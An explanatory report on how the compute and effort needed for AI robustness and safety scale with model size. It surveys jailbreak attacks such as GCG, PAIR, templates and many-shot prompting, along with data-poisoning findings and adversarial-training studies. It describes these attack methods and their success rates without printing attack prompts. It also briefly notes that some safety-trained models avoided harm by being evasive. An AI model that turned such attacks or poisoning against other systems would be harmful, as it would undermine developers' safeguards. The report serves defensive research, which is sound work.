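# How robustness and safety costs scale with AI capability: what has been measured

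## What does it mean for the cost of safety to grow with capability?

The scaling of safety costs is how the work needed to keep an AI system's risk at a fixed level changes as the system becomes more capable. Most research on it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first pre-train a model on huge amounts of text, from which it learns patterns. They then refine its behaviour in post-training, which includes training it to refuse harmful requests. When they build a larger or better model, they have to repeat the safety work, or at least check that the earlier work is still effective.

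If each more capable model needs only a little more safety work than the last, safety slowly becomes a small part of the budget. If each needs far more, developers eventually have to choose between slowing down and accepting more danger. Researchers often call the burden of safety relative to capability work the safety tax (or alignment tax). According to the entry *Alignment Tax* on LessWrong, a forum with a lot of discussion of AI safety, the term covers developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money.

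### The requirement curve

A tax continues indefinitely, but researchers also commonly talk of "solving" alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions) and then no longer having to invest in it. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) reconciles the two ideas by letting the tax vary with capability. We can plot the safety investment needed to avert the danger from a technology against that technology's capability, and call the resulting line the requirement curve. Solving the problem and paying a tax indefinitely then correspond to two possible shapes of the curve.

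With a "once-and-done" problem, the curve climbs until somebody finds a solution and then goes flat. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals this way, and fire-resistant materials turned out to work for much bigger buildings than their first users had in mind. Cotton-Barratt's example of an ongoing problem is computer security, where new infrastructure keeps creating new ways to break in, so the curve keeps climbing. Most problems are probably a mix of the two types, and these examples are too. Error-correcting codes make every transmission slightly less efficient, and many individual security holes have clean, permanent fixes.

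In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described two similar possibilities. Each new generation of models might need a fixed amount of alignment work, or a fixed amount of work, done once, might yield a solution that scales indefinitely. In the first case, total work grows slowly with model size. If each generation is ten times larger than the last, a thousandfold increase in size requires three times the fixed amount. Leike judged that most of the cost of aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, did not depend on the model's size, so that cost would stay mostly flat as models grow. But Leike also expected existing techniques to stop working at some point, for instance once models do tasks that humans struggle to evaluate, and the cost could then jump.

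A safety tax can be expressed as a rate only if safety and capability are measured in the same unit. Cotton-Barratt suggests measuring both by their inputs, in dollars or researcher-months. A 10% tax then means spending ten cents on safety for every dollar spent on capability. If the required safety spending stays below 10% of capability spending at every level of capability, a developer who always spends 10% stays safe. Cotton-Barratt expects the required rate for a typical technology to rise to a peak and then settle, because a weak technology needs little protection and a mature one needs only the running costs of known methods. In between, people are still spending resources to find those methods. For AI, Cotton-Barratt puts the peak at systems mildly to moderately beyond human intelligence. The argument rests on general considerations rather than data, and Cotton-Barratt allows for several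 peaks, or for none higher than the final level.

Safety is a matter of degree, but the curve so far has treated it as yes-or-no. More investment usually reduces risk, so there is a separate curve for each level of tolerated risk, like contour lines on a map, with stricter levels higher up. A fixed budget can also be compared with the curves to see which ones it crosses. The curves are close together where engineers understand a problem well and extra safety mostly means extra redundancy. They are far apart where nobody knows how hard the problem is, and the same budget might buy a great deal of safety or very little. Any measurement therefore has to start by fixing a target level of risk, because each level has its own curve.

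### A power law and its threshold

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a simple formula for such a curve:

B(N) = aN^α

Here N is the capability measure, the quantity that stands in for capability. It could be the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the computation used in training, or a score on a test, and the choice changes the curve's shape. B is the safety burden, the amount of a stated resource needed to bring one model to one fixed safety target by one stated method. The constant a sets the overall size of the burden, and the power α, called the scaling exponent, sets how fast it grows with N. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, the formula gives a straight line with slope α.

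If α = 0.6, a model ten times larger needs about four times (10^0.6) the safety effort. If the developer's total budget also grows tenfold, the share spent on safety falls to about four-tenths of what it was, for example from 5% to about 2%.

If the burden grows as N^α and the budget grows in proportion to N, the burden's share of the budget is proportional to N^(α−1). As models grow, this share shrinks towards zero if α is below 1, stays constant if α equals 1, and rises without limit if α is above 1. Canale calls the last case alignment debt.

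| Scaling exponent α | Effort for a model 10 times larger | Safety's share of a proportional budget | Effort for a model 100 times larger | Safety's share of a proportional budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 0.01 |
| 0.6 | × 4 | × 0.4 | × 16 | × 0.16 |
| 1 | × 10 | × 1 | × 100 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | × 32 | × 3.2 | × 1,000 | × 10 |

Safety spending can rise even as its share of the budget falls. With an exponent (α) of 0.6, a tenfold increase in model size makes safety cost four times as much, and the developer has to find the extra people and computers. When α is above 1, the share grows, but it can take a very long time to become a problem. If safety starts at 5% of the budget, it takes up the whole budget once models are 400 times larger at α = 1.5, but only once they are about three million times larger at α = 1.2. Over any range of sizes that developers will actually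 cross, the starting share can matter as much as the exponent.

The threshold is 1 in this example only because the budget grows in proportion to N. If the budget grows as N^β, safety's share of it scales as N^(α−β) and the threshold is β. In practice, β can easily differ from 1. Suppose N is the number of parameters, and the developer increases the training data in proportion, as a common recipe for efficient training recommends. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so it grows as N². If that computation is the budget, safety's share falls even at α = 1.5, because a tenfold larger model needs about 32 times the safety effort but has 100 times the computation. The budget can also grow more slowly than N. If a safety team's hours grow only with the square root of model size, the threshold is 0.5, and the burden in the worked example, where α = 0.6, slowly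 outgrows the team's hours.

The unit used to count training can also mislead. Each training example takes more computation on a larger model, roughly in proportion to the model's size, so the exponent for how training grows with model size is one higher in computation than in examples. A larger model may therefore need fewer examples but more computation, as when an exponent of −0.4 in examples becomes 0.6 in computation.

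A power law does not fit the shapes that Cotton-Barratt drew very well, because it is a straight line on log-log axes and has no plateaus or peaks. One remedy is to use the local slope, which is the exponent measured between neighbouring model sizes instead of over the whole range. For a once-and-done problem, the local slope falls to zero. The required tax rate rises wherever the local slope is above the threshold, and peaks at the model size where the slope falls back below the threshold.

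The two vertical axes also measure different things, and changing the slope doesn't fix this. Cotton-Barratt counts all investment in safety, including research into how to make a system safe. Canale's burden counts only the cost of applying a method that already exists. The measured burden can therefore stay low at every size even when most of the expense is in inventing the next method.

### What a study can count as burden

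The most direct approach is to pick a target, train the model until it meets the target, and record how many training examples or how much computation that took. A target consists of a test and a tolerated failure rate, such as giving forbidden help on at most 10% of the test requests. Because a model that refuses everything would pass such a test, Canale asks for a cap on refusals of harmless requests and another on lost capability. Effort to target is the measure closest to the requirement curve, but it has awkward cases. A model that passes before any training has a burden of zero, and if a model never passes, the result shows only that its burden exceeds the effort the researchers put in. The measured burden also depends on the training recipe, so an inefficient recipe makes safety look harder to achieve than it is.

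Researchers can instead run a fixed search for failures, with a fixed budget, and count the distinct failures it finds. Each failure needs a correction, and if each correction also takes more work as models grow, the two exponents add. For example, if the number of failures grows as N^0.5 and the work to fix each one grows as N^0.7, the total work grows as N^1.2, which is above the threshold even though neither part is. This measure can mislead if the same search misses a growing share of the failures in stronger models, because the count could then fall even if the models had no fewer failures.

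The remaining measure is the capability a model loses in reaching the target. Leike proposed measuring this loss by the extra computation needed to make up for it when the model runs. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match its old performance, the tax is 100%. The choice of capability tests determines which losses are detected. Safety training sometimes improves the scores, which makes the loss negative. A power law aN^α with a positive a cannot describe a negative loss because it never goes below zero.

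Safety costs need not apply to everything a system does. In *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026), Ozzie Gooen argues that fewer than 1% of tasks carry catastrophic risk and that expensive, very safe systems should be reserved for them. If safe handling makes a task ten times as expensive but applies to one task in a hundred, total costs rise by only 9%. This approach requires someone to identify the dangerous tasks beforehand.

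None of the three measures includes delay, the calendar time between finishing a pre-trained model and having one safe enough to release, which Leike lists as a separate tax. They also don't give an exponent for "safety" in general, because each result applies to one risk, one method and one test. The effort of training a model to resist attacks may grow quite differently from the effort of stopping it from flattering its users. A better method can lower the starting effort, the exponent, or both, so a fitted curve reflects current methods as much as it reflects the models.

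### Attacks as a measuring instrument

The usual way to test the risk that people will misuse a model is to attack it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a user's attack that aims to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. In practice, this means an input that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks work for only some requests. A universal jailbreak is more worrying because it is a single attack that works across a wide range of forbidden requests to one model.

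The attack success rate is the share of attacked requests on which the attack works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines it over up to K attempts, counting a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently works with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety attempts bring that chance to about 60%, although the attack itself is no better. The formula is only an illustration, because real attempts are rarely independent and some requests are harder than others. A success rate means almost nothing without the number of attempts. Burden also depends on that number, because keeping the rate under 10% in ninety attempts is a very different target from keeping it under 10% in one.

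Two attack success rates may not be comparable even when they are based on the same number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that the rate depends on which harmful requests the testers chose and on who or what judges whether an answer is a success. They liken careless use of the rate to a drug trial that compares two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other. The rate also depends on the attacker. When the attacker is an AI model, researchers use the term "capability gap" for the difference between the attacker's and the target's scores on a capability test.

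Adversarial training is the standard way to use attacks to defend a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a process in which developers construct inputs designed to make the model fail, then train the model to recognise and handle them. Both steps use computation, and searching for attacks that still work can take a large part of the total.

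The natural baseline for the compute used in adversarial training is pretraining compute, the computation a developer uses for a model's main training run before any safety training. Pretraining is the most compute-intensive stage of development, and researchers measure it in floating-point operations, the basic additions and multiplications a chip carries out. Adversarial training can be measured in the same unit, so dividing its compute by pretraining compute gives the safety share described by the power law. If pretraining compute grows in proportion to N and a small model needs adversarial training equal to 1% of its pretraining compute to reach the target, then with α = 0.6 a model a hundred times larger needs about 0.16%.

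## Do larger models become harder to attack without extra safety work?

If larger models were naturally harder to attack, the safety burden would shrink as models grew. In the first large test, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers red-teamed Anthropic's models (attacked them on purpose to find failures) at three sizes between 2.7 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they grew, but size made little difference to three other types, including plain language models. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of harmful requests and automated attacks, found no relation between size and robustness within six model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

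A family is a set of models that one developer builds to similar designs at different sizes. Comparing sizes within a family is usually the closest researchers can get to changing size alone, because training differs so much between families. *HarmBench* found large differences in robustness between families. It also found that the largest models failed more often on requests to reproduce copyrighted text, an exception to the flat trend. This may be because a model has to remember a text, as well as comply with the request, to reproduce it. For all other requests, any attempt to comply counted as a failure, so a clumsy answer from a small model counted as much as a skilled one from a large model.

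### Models with no safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) considered three model sizes too few to show a clear trend and covered a much wider range. They used Pythia, a family of open research models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Alibaba's more modern Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion.

The researchers mostly studied classifiers rather than chatbots. They replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the model on 20,000 examples of a task. This makes a successful attack easy to define as one that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. It also allows a fair comparison with tiny models, which can't hold a useful conversation but can do simple classification. Even the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of emails correctly as spam or not spam. To avoid mistaking weak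 ability for weak robustness, they attacked only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

Two of the six tasks were standard ones, detecting spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones (the IMDB dataset). In two others, the model judged which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful or more harmless. The last two were mechanical checks of whether two passwords match and which of two words is longer. Each of the three attacks adds a short string to the input. RandomToken, the baseline, tries strings at random. GCG is much stronger and uses the model's gradients to guide its search, so the attacker needs access to the model's parameters. BEAST also searches for an effective string, but without gradients.

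Larger models resisted the GCG attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, attack success fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On spam, attack success was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On word length, size made no visible difference. Accuracy on unattacked inputs doesn't explain the pattern, because it rose by similar amounts on film reviews (from 86% to 96%) and word length (from 88% to 96%), but larger models resisted attack better on film reviews and not on word length.

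Success rates can be compared between model sizes on the same task but not between tasks, because the researchers adjusted the strength of the attack for each task to keep success away from 0% and 100%. GCG ran for ten rounds of search on film reviews and spam but only two on word length.

The Qwen2.5 results were even less clear. Larger models did somewhat better on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, no better on spam, and not obviously better on judging helpfulness. The differences between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes, and suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pretraining dataset, much of it written by larger models, also contributed.

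Attack success did fall steadily with size in one test, which measured whether GCG could get the chatbot versions of Qwen2.5 to answer harmful questions they had refused. Howe and colleagues think this is because Alibaba had given these versions safety training, since they also found that larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training. That could also explain why the models tested by Ganguli and colleagues became harder to attack with size only when trained on human feedback.

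### What an attack costs

Howe and colleagues varied the computation spent on each attack to measure how much more work an attacker needs to raise the success rate, which a test at one fixed attack strength can't show. Success rose smoothly with computation at every model size. Larger Pythia models needed more rounds of attack to reach a given success rate, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed a similar number of rounds. Attacking a larger model always took more total computation, but this is close to automatic, because every round runs the target model and larger models take more computation to run.

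To remove this effect, they divided the attack's compute by the target's pretraining compute. An attack of k rounds on a model with N parameters costs roughly ckN operations, where c depends on the attack. Pretraining costs roughly 6ND, where D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The ratio is then:

ckN / 6ND = ck / 6D

Every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the compute for a given number of attack rounds is the same fraction of pretraining compute at every model size. Any difference in attack success at that fraction comes from how robust the model is.

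The cancellation is rougher for Qwen2.5. Alibaba hasn't published exact token counts, and Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the others on 10.5 trillion. If a developer increases the training text along with model size, a fixed number of attack rounds uses a smaller fraction of pretraining compute on larger models. A larger model then looks easier to attack by this measure, even if it is just as resistant.

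After the division, larger models still usually cost more to attack, and extra compute often gained the attacker less. The researchers described this with a straight-line fit:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a log C + b

Here p is the attack success rate and C is attack compute as a fraction of pretraining compute. When p is small, it grows roughly as C^a. With a = 1, doubling the compute doubles the success rate, but with a = 0.5, doubling the success rate takes four times the compute. In most combinations of model family, task and attack, a was smaller for larger models. Under GCG, though, a hardly depended on size for password matching and word length, and on spam, extra compute improved BEAST's success more against larger Pythia models.

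In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the compute used to attack three sizes of Qwen2.5 chatbots that already had safety training. The harmful requests came from *HarmBench*. Besides GCG, they used PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, and JailBroken, which applies ready-made templates. They recorded the average compute spent by the time an attack had worked on half the requests.

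| Attack | Compute to break half the requests, in trillions of operations (0.5B / 3B / 7B parameters) | Success within ten steps (0.5B / 7B parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 / 174 / 400 | 99% / 73% |
| PAIR | 16 / 34 / 39 | 99% / 97% |
| JailBroken | 8 / 13 / 23 | 99% / 94% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size gives strong protection against attacks that need a lot of compute, but little protection against those that don't. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of operations rose twentyfold for GCG and only 2.8-fold for the templates. But the largest model is about fifteen times the size of the smallest, so most of the twentyfold rise comes from running a bigger model. Divided by model size, the operations rose by about a third for GCG and fell by about four-fifths for the templates. The totals also include the model that judges each answer, which uses about the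 same compute whatever the target, so they understate how much the compute for the attack itself changed.

The success rates within ten steps avoid both problems and support a milder version of the conclusion. GCG was noticeably less successful against the largest model, while the success rates of the other two attacks barely changed. An attacker who could choose whichever working method took the least effort would have found the largest model almost as easy to break as the smallest.

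### Size compared with training recipe

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models from 13 families, between 3 and 235 billion parameters, and found no general correlation between size and safety. Most released chatbots have had some safety training, so this suggests that larger models do not always learn more from it. Google's Gemma models became safer with size, but in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama, Qwen and a group of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the larger models were more vulnerable. Some of these trends rest on very few models. GPT-OSS has only two sizes, 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the smaller was the safest of all 32 models.

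Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, seem at first to contradict this. They ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models, and overall scores within families rose with size up to about 4 billion parameters before levelling off. Qwen3.5, for example, went from 59 points out of 100 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73 at 4 billion, then gained only three more by 27 billion. But the overall score averages nine areas, including factual accuracy and writing secure code, where larger models do better partly because they are more competent. The scores for resisting jailbreaks had no such shared pattern. They rose with size in Qwen3.5 but fell in Gemma 3 and Llama 3:

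| Family | About 1B parameters | 2–4B | 8–12B | 27B or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 54.5 (0.8B) | 62.8 (2B), 98.6 (4B) | 98.8 (9B) | 99.5 (27B) |
| Gemma 3 | 53.5 (1B) | 49.2 (4B) | 49.7 (12B) | 48.0 (27B) |
| Llama 3 | 67.6 (1B) | 58.3 (3B) | 55.4 (8B) | 47.8 (70B) |

Higher scores mean more resistance. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3's overall score rose by four points while its jailbreak score fell by four. The Llama row mixes versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, so its models differ in more than size. Between 2 and 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 improved abruptly, leaving almost no room for further improvement, but its score on the platform's general safety tests fell from 96 to 85.

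Changes in training can affect robustness much more than changes in size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, the templates succeeded on 50% of requests within ten steps. After the last stage of reinforcement learning, they succeeded on 90%. In the same study, making Qwen2.5 fifteen times larger reduced the templates' success rate by only five percentage points.

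Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, can reduce robustness even more. Deniz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9 for handling deliberately altered text, while a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6. Li and colleagues found that the same kind of distillation raised one attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 70B from 7.9% to 58.6%. In both cases the developers were trying to improve reasoning, and the loss of robustness was a side effect.

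### Planning ability and awareness of danger

Being more competent can make a model look safer even when no one is attacking it. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, asked models to plan a robot's actions in situations with a hidden danger. In one example, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table achieves the goal, but putting it in a closed drawer also keeps the child safe. The model gets a description of the scene but no warning about which actions are dangerous. A program then checks whether the plan works and whether it triggers a danger.

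The researchers measured planning ability as the share of tasks with a workable plan, and safety awareness as the share of plans that avoid danger, whether or not they would work. Across 18 open models from 3 to 671 billion parameters, planning ability rose by 26.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, while safety awareness rose by 4.5 points. Safety awareness improved 0.17 times as fast as planning ability (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.34).

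The share of tasks completed safely still rose by 12 points per tenfold increase, because it is roughly the product of planning ability and safety awareness. If safety awareness stays at 50% while planning ability rises from 10% to 50%, safe completions rise from 5% to 25% of tasks, but so do workable plans that cause harm. Judged only by safe completions, the model would look five times better even though it is no better at noticing danger.

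This comparison is less controlled than one within a single family, because the 18 models differ in training as well as size. The 0.17 is a ratio of percentage points, not a scaling exponent. Planning ability also had more room to rise because it started near zero. Three proprietary models that reason before answering reached 71–81% safety awareness, while no open model exceeded 57%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training method caused the difference, but the developers haven't published enough detail to confirm it.

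### Where larger models do worse

Some attacks exploit abilities that improve with size. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) showed that long prompts containing many examples of bad behaviour could jailbreak the leading models of the time, and that longer prompts succeeded more often. Howe and colleagues note that these attacks often work better on larger models with room for longer prompts, but that the cause is unclear. The extra examples might be responsible, or models built to read long prompts might be easier to attack in general.

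Data poisoning instead adds harmful examples to a model's training data. *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, covers 24 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The larger ones learned harmful behaviour faster, even from very little harmful data. The same quick learning helps larger models in adversarial training.

Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs almost the same number of poisoned documents across model sizes. Larger models usually train on more text, so these documents make up a smaller share of it. A defence that looks for a fixed percentage of bad data would become less useful as models grew, and the developer would have to check more text to find the same few documents.

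### Paying for robustness separately

If size alone doesn't reliably improve robustness, developers have to work on robustness separately. Ganguli and colleagues found that models using rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size. For each turn, the system wrote sixteen candidate answers and kept the two that a second model ranked least harmful. Attack success was low and stayed about the same as the models grew, so the protection came from the method rather than from size. Generating the extra answers takes more computation every time someone uses the model, and these models were also less useful because they often avoided harm by being evasive.

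If robustness stays flat as models grow without extra safety work, they remain about as far from a fixed robustness target, but the work needed to close that distance may still change. The target also has to become stricter if the aim is to hold risk constant. Expected harm is roughly the number of attacks, times the share that succeed, times the damage each success does. If a more capable model can do ten times as much damage, its attack success rate has to fall to a tenth, for example from 10% to 1%. If it also attracts twice as many attacks, the rate has to fall to 0.5%.

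## How much more adversarial training does a larger model need?

Larger models need fewer adversarial examples to become robust, but each example takes more computation, and total computation still rises with model size. Howe and colleagues found this by adversarially training the Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers they had already tested without safety training. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, the team presents adversarial training as the next thing to try because making models bigger had done little for robustness.

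### The training loop

In each round of training, the researchers ran GCG, the gradient-guided attack, against the current version of the model on 200 training examples. They attacked the current version because strings that fooled an earlier one may no longer work. They added the results to a growing pool of attacked examples, then trained the model on 1,000 examples, with at most 800 from the pool and the rest from the original clean data. Once the pool held more than 800 examples, they favoured recent ones and those the model handled worst.

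The researchers also increased GCG's search from 8 steps per example at the start of training to 64 at the end, because an attack of constant strength would rarely have worked on the later versions of each model. They trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, to keep compute similar across sizes.

They then tested the models with 128 steps of GCG, twice as many as in any round of training. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

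Models of different sizes gained robustness from adversarial training at similar rates. Larger models that started out more robust kept their lead but didn't extend it. They needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but used more compute in total.

### How fast the compute grows

Howe and colleagues didn't fit a scaling exponent to this trade-off, but Canale used their released data to estimate one in October 2026. Canale preregistered the method, code and decision rule before looking at the outcomes, so the results couldn't influence the choice of method.

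Canale used eight sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with spam detection as the main task and two training runs per size. A model's burden is all the compute spent on defence, including the search for attacks, until 128 steps of the GCG attack succeed on at most 10% of examples. The model must meet this target again at the next test and keep its accuracy on clean inputs within two percentage points of its starting value. Howe and colleagues tested the models only every few rounds, so each burden is known only as a range, and Canale fitted the power law to these ranges.

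All 16 runs reached the target. The adversarial training compute they needed grew with model size N as N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78), so the largest model, about 340 times the size of the smallest, needed about 33 times as much. Pretraining compute grew 340-fold, so adversarial training fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to about 0.03%. The number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42, so the largest model needed about a twelfth as many as the smallest.

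The other three tasks gave lower exponents:

| Task | Scaling exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

Canale widened these intervals to allow for running eight analyses, and counted a burden as growing more slowly than the budget only if the whole widened interval was below 0.9. Spam narrowly passed, with an upper limit of 0.89, and word length narrowly failed, with 0.93. The spam result didn't depend much on the target or on any one model size. The exponent was 0.58 with a target of 5% and 0.47 with a target of 20%, and it stayed between 0.55 and 0.66 when any one model size was left out.

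The training schedule is a more serious problem. Small models trained for many rounds against attacks that strengthened slowly, while large models faced strong attacks almost immediately. Canale points out that this probably made small models appear to need more adversarial training, and so made the exponent look lower than it would with one schedule for every size. The bias could be large, because the largest model in the reanalysis had a twelfth as many scheduled rounds as the smallest, and the number of examples needed fell by about the same factor. If robustness depended mainly on how far the attack had strengthened, the schedule alone could produce much of the trend.

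The four smallest models shared a schedule and gave an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to be informative. Weak evidence (p = 0.06) also suggests that the local slope rises with size, in which case 0.60 would understate the growth among the larger models. Canale's later experiments on other behaviours avoid the scheduling problem by using one recipe at every size.

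### Attacks the model has not trained on

The exponent of 0.60 applies when a developer knows which attack to expect, because the models were both trained and tested on GCG. Howe and colleagues also released results for models trained on RandomToken, a baseline attack that tries random strings. When Canale measured these against GCG, no model of any size reached the 10% target on any of the four tasks. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. No exponent can be calculated for this recipe because reaching the target would have required more adversarial training than the researchers ran.

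This weak training helped the small models more than the large ones, and GCG's success rate against the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models learned a simple lesson about unexpected strings at the end of the input, which was of little further use to larger models. Training on GCG, a strong attack, worked better and also made models of every size robust to the weaker BEAST attack.

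Larger models did better when the attack differed slightly from the one used in training, where the added string always came at the end of the input. When the researchers moved the string to nine-tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness on the spam task, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. With the string at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably robust. This last test took a lot of compute, so the researchers ran it with only one random seed.

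The change is small, since the attack method and the task stay the same, yet it defeats the training completely. A developer who wanted protection against it would have to include it in the training, along with every other variation that the model doesn't generalise to. The total amount of training needed therefore depends on both the number of such variations and the size of the model, and Canale's exponent measures only the effect of size.

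### When the attacker also spends more

So far the attack has had a fixed strength. To let both attacker and defender use more compute, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute used for adversarial training against the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, with one curve for each model size. Both are shown as shares of pretraining compute, on logarithmic axes. For Pythia on the spam task, the defence axis runs from about 0.01% to 1%, and they put the attack on a single input at roughly a millionth to a hundred-millionth of pretraining compute.

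Defence therefore seems to take far more compute than attack, but the developer trains the model once, while the attacker needs more compute for every input. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the compute for adversarial training forces the attacker to double theirs to succeed as often. Every curve had a slope below 1, so if both sides double their compute on the same model, the attack success rate goes up. The slopes were even lower for attacks that the model hadn't trained on.

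The slope describes what happens when both sides spend more on one model. It doesn't contradict Canale's finding that robustness takes up a shrinking share of the budget, because Canale's exponent describes what happens when the model grows and the attack stays the same length. The curves also shift up and to the left as models grow, which means that larger models need less adversarial training (as a share of pretraining) to withstand the same attack.

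A simple formula shows how both can be true. Let d be the compute for adversarial training and a the compute the attacker needs, both as shares of pretraining compute. On a log-log plot, a straight line with slope s corresponds to:

a = k d^s

The value of k depends on the size of the model, so it is fixed for any one model. If s is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling d multiplies a by 2^0.5, or about 1.4, so an attacker who has also doubled their spending has more than they need.

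In Canale's analysis, a is fixed because the attack always has 128 steps, and for Pythia a given number of steps is the same share of pretraining compute at every model size. The required d falls as N^−0.4. With s at 0.5, the formula gives this result if k grows as N^0.2, which would make k about 1.6 times as high for a model ten times larger.

| Change | Attack compute needed, as a share of pretraining | Attack compute spent, as a share of pretraining | Side that gains |
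|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, both sides double their share | × 1.4 | × 2 | Attacker |
| Model 10 times larger, shares unchanged | × 1.6 | × 1 | Defender |
| Model 2 times larger, both double their share | × 1.6 | × 2 | Attacker |
| Model 10 times larger, both double their share | × 2.2 | × 2 | Defender, slightly |

With these numbers, each time both sides double their spending, the model has to grow about 5.7-fold to cancel out the effect. The outcome depends on whether spending on attack and defence grows faster or slower than this as models get larger, which neither study measured. If the slope were steeper, the defender would need less model growth to break even.

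Howe and colleagues suggest that if the curves keep shifting, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. In a literal comparison of compute, that point is a long way off. The largest model in Canale's analysis needed adversarial training equal to about 0.03% of its pretraining compute, roughly 300 times the compute of the largest attacks on the plot's scale. If the gap closes as N^0.4, where N is model size, models would have to become more than a million times larger. But a defence can be worthwhile long before then, because the developer trains it in only once and it protects against many attacks. The attackers here also differ only in how much compute they use, while real attackers can become more skilled.

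A better method might improve both the slope and the exponent. GCG finds attacked examples slowly, and Howe and colleagues note that searching a model's internal representations instead of strings of text takes less compute. Developers also use defences besides adversarial training, such as separate models that screen inputs and outputs.

### The older evidence from image classifiers

Researchers have studied adversarial training for much longer in image classifiers, where the results look far worse for the defender. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The attacker may change every pixel slightly, usually too little for a person to notice. Between 2018 and 2023, the best accuracy under attack rose from 44% to 71%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures approached 100%.

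In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 classifiers to measure how much more compute improves robustness. They varied model size, the strength of the attack used in training, training length and the use of synthetic images. Among the best results at each level of compute, accuracy under attack grew as compute to the power 0.01. Ten times the compute therefore raises accuracy by about 2%, for example from 60% to 61.4%. Getting from 60% to 66% would take roughly 14,000 times the compute, but this estimate is very uncertain because such a small exponent is rounded to two decimals.

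Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that part of the problem was inefficient training. They modelled how robustness depends on model size and the number and quality of training images, and concluded that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A model less than a third of its size, trained on more data with the same compute, did about one percentage point better. Their best model reached 73.7%.

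Even with efficient training and unlimited perfect data, their scaling laws predict that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, about the same as people's accuracy on the attacked pictures. Reaching that level would take around 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Their best model took over 10^21 operations and fell 16 percentage points short, so closing the gap could take up to a billion times as much computation.

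People don't reach 100% because some of the attacked pictures no longer show what their labels say. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 pictures that had fooled the best model. Using their answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged 727 invalid, either because the object had become unrecognisable or because the picture now seemed to show something else. Without these, the model's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The human figures assume that people would have correctly classified every picture the model got right. No amount of adversarial training would reach a target of 95% on the original test, partly because the test includes these invalid pictures.

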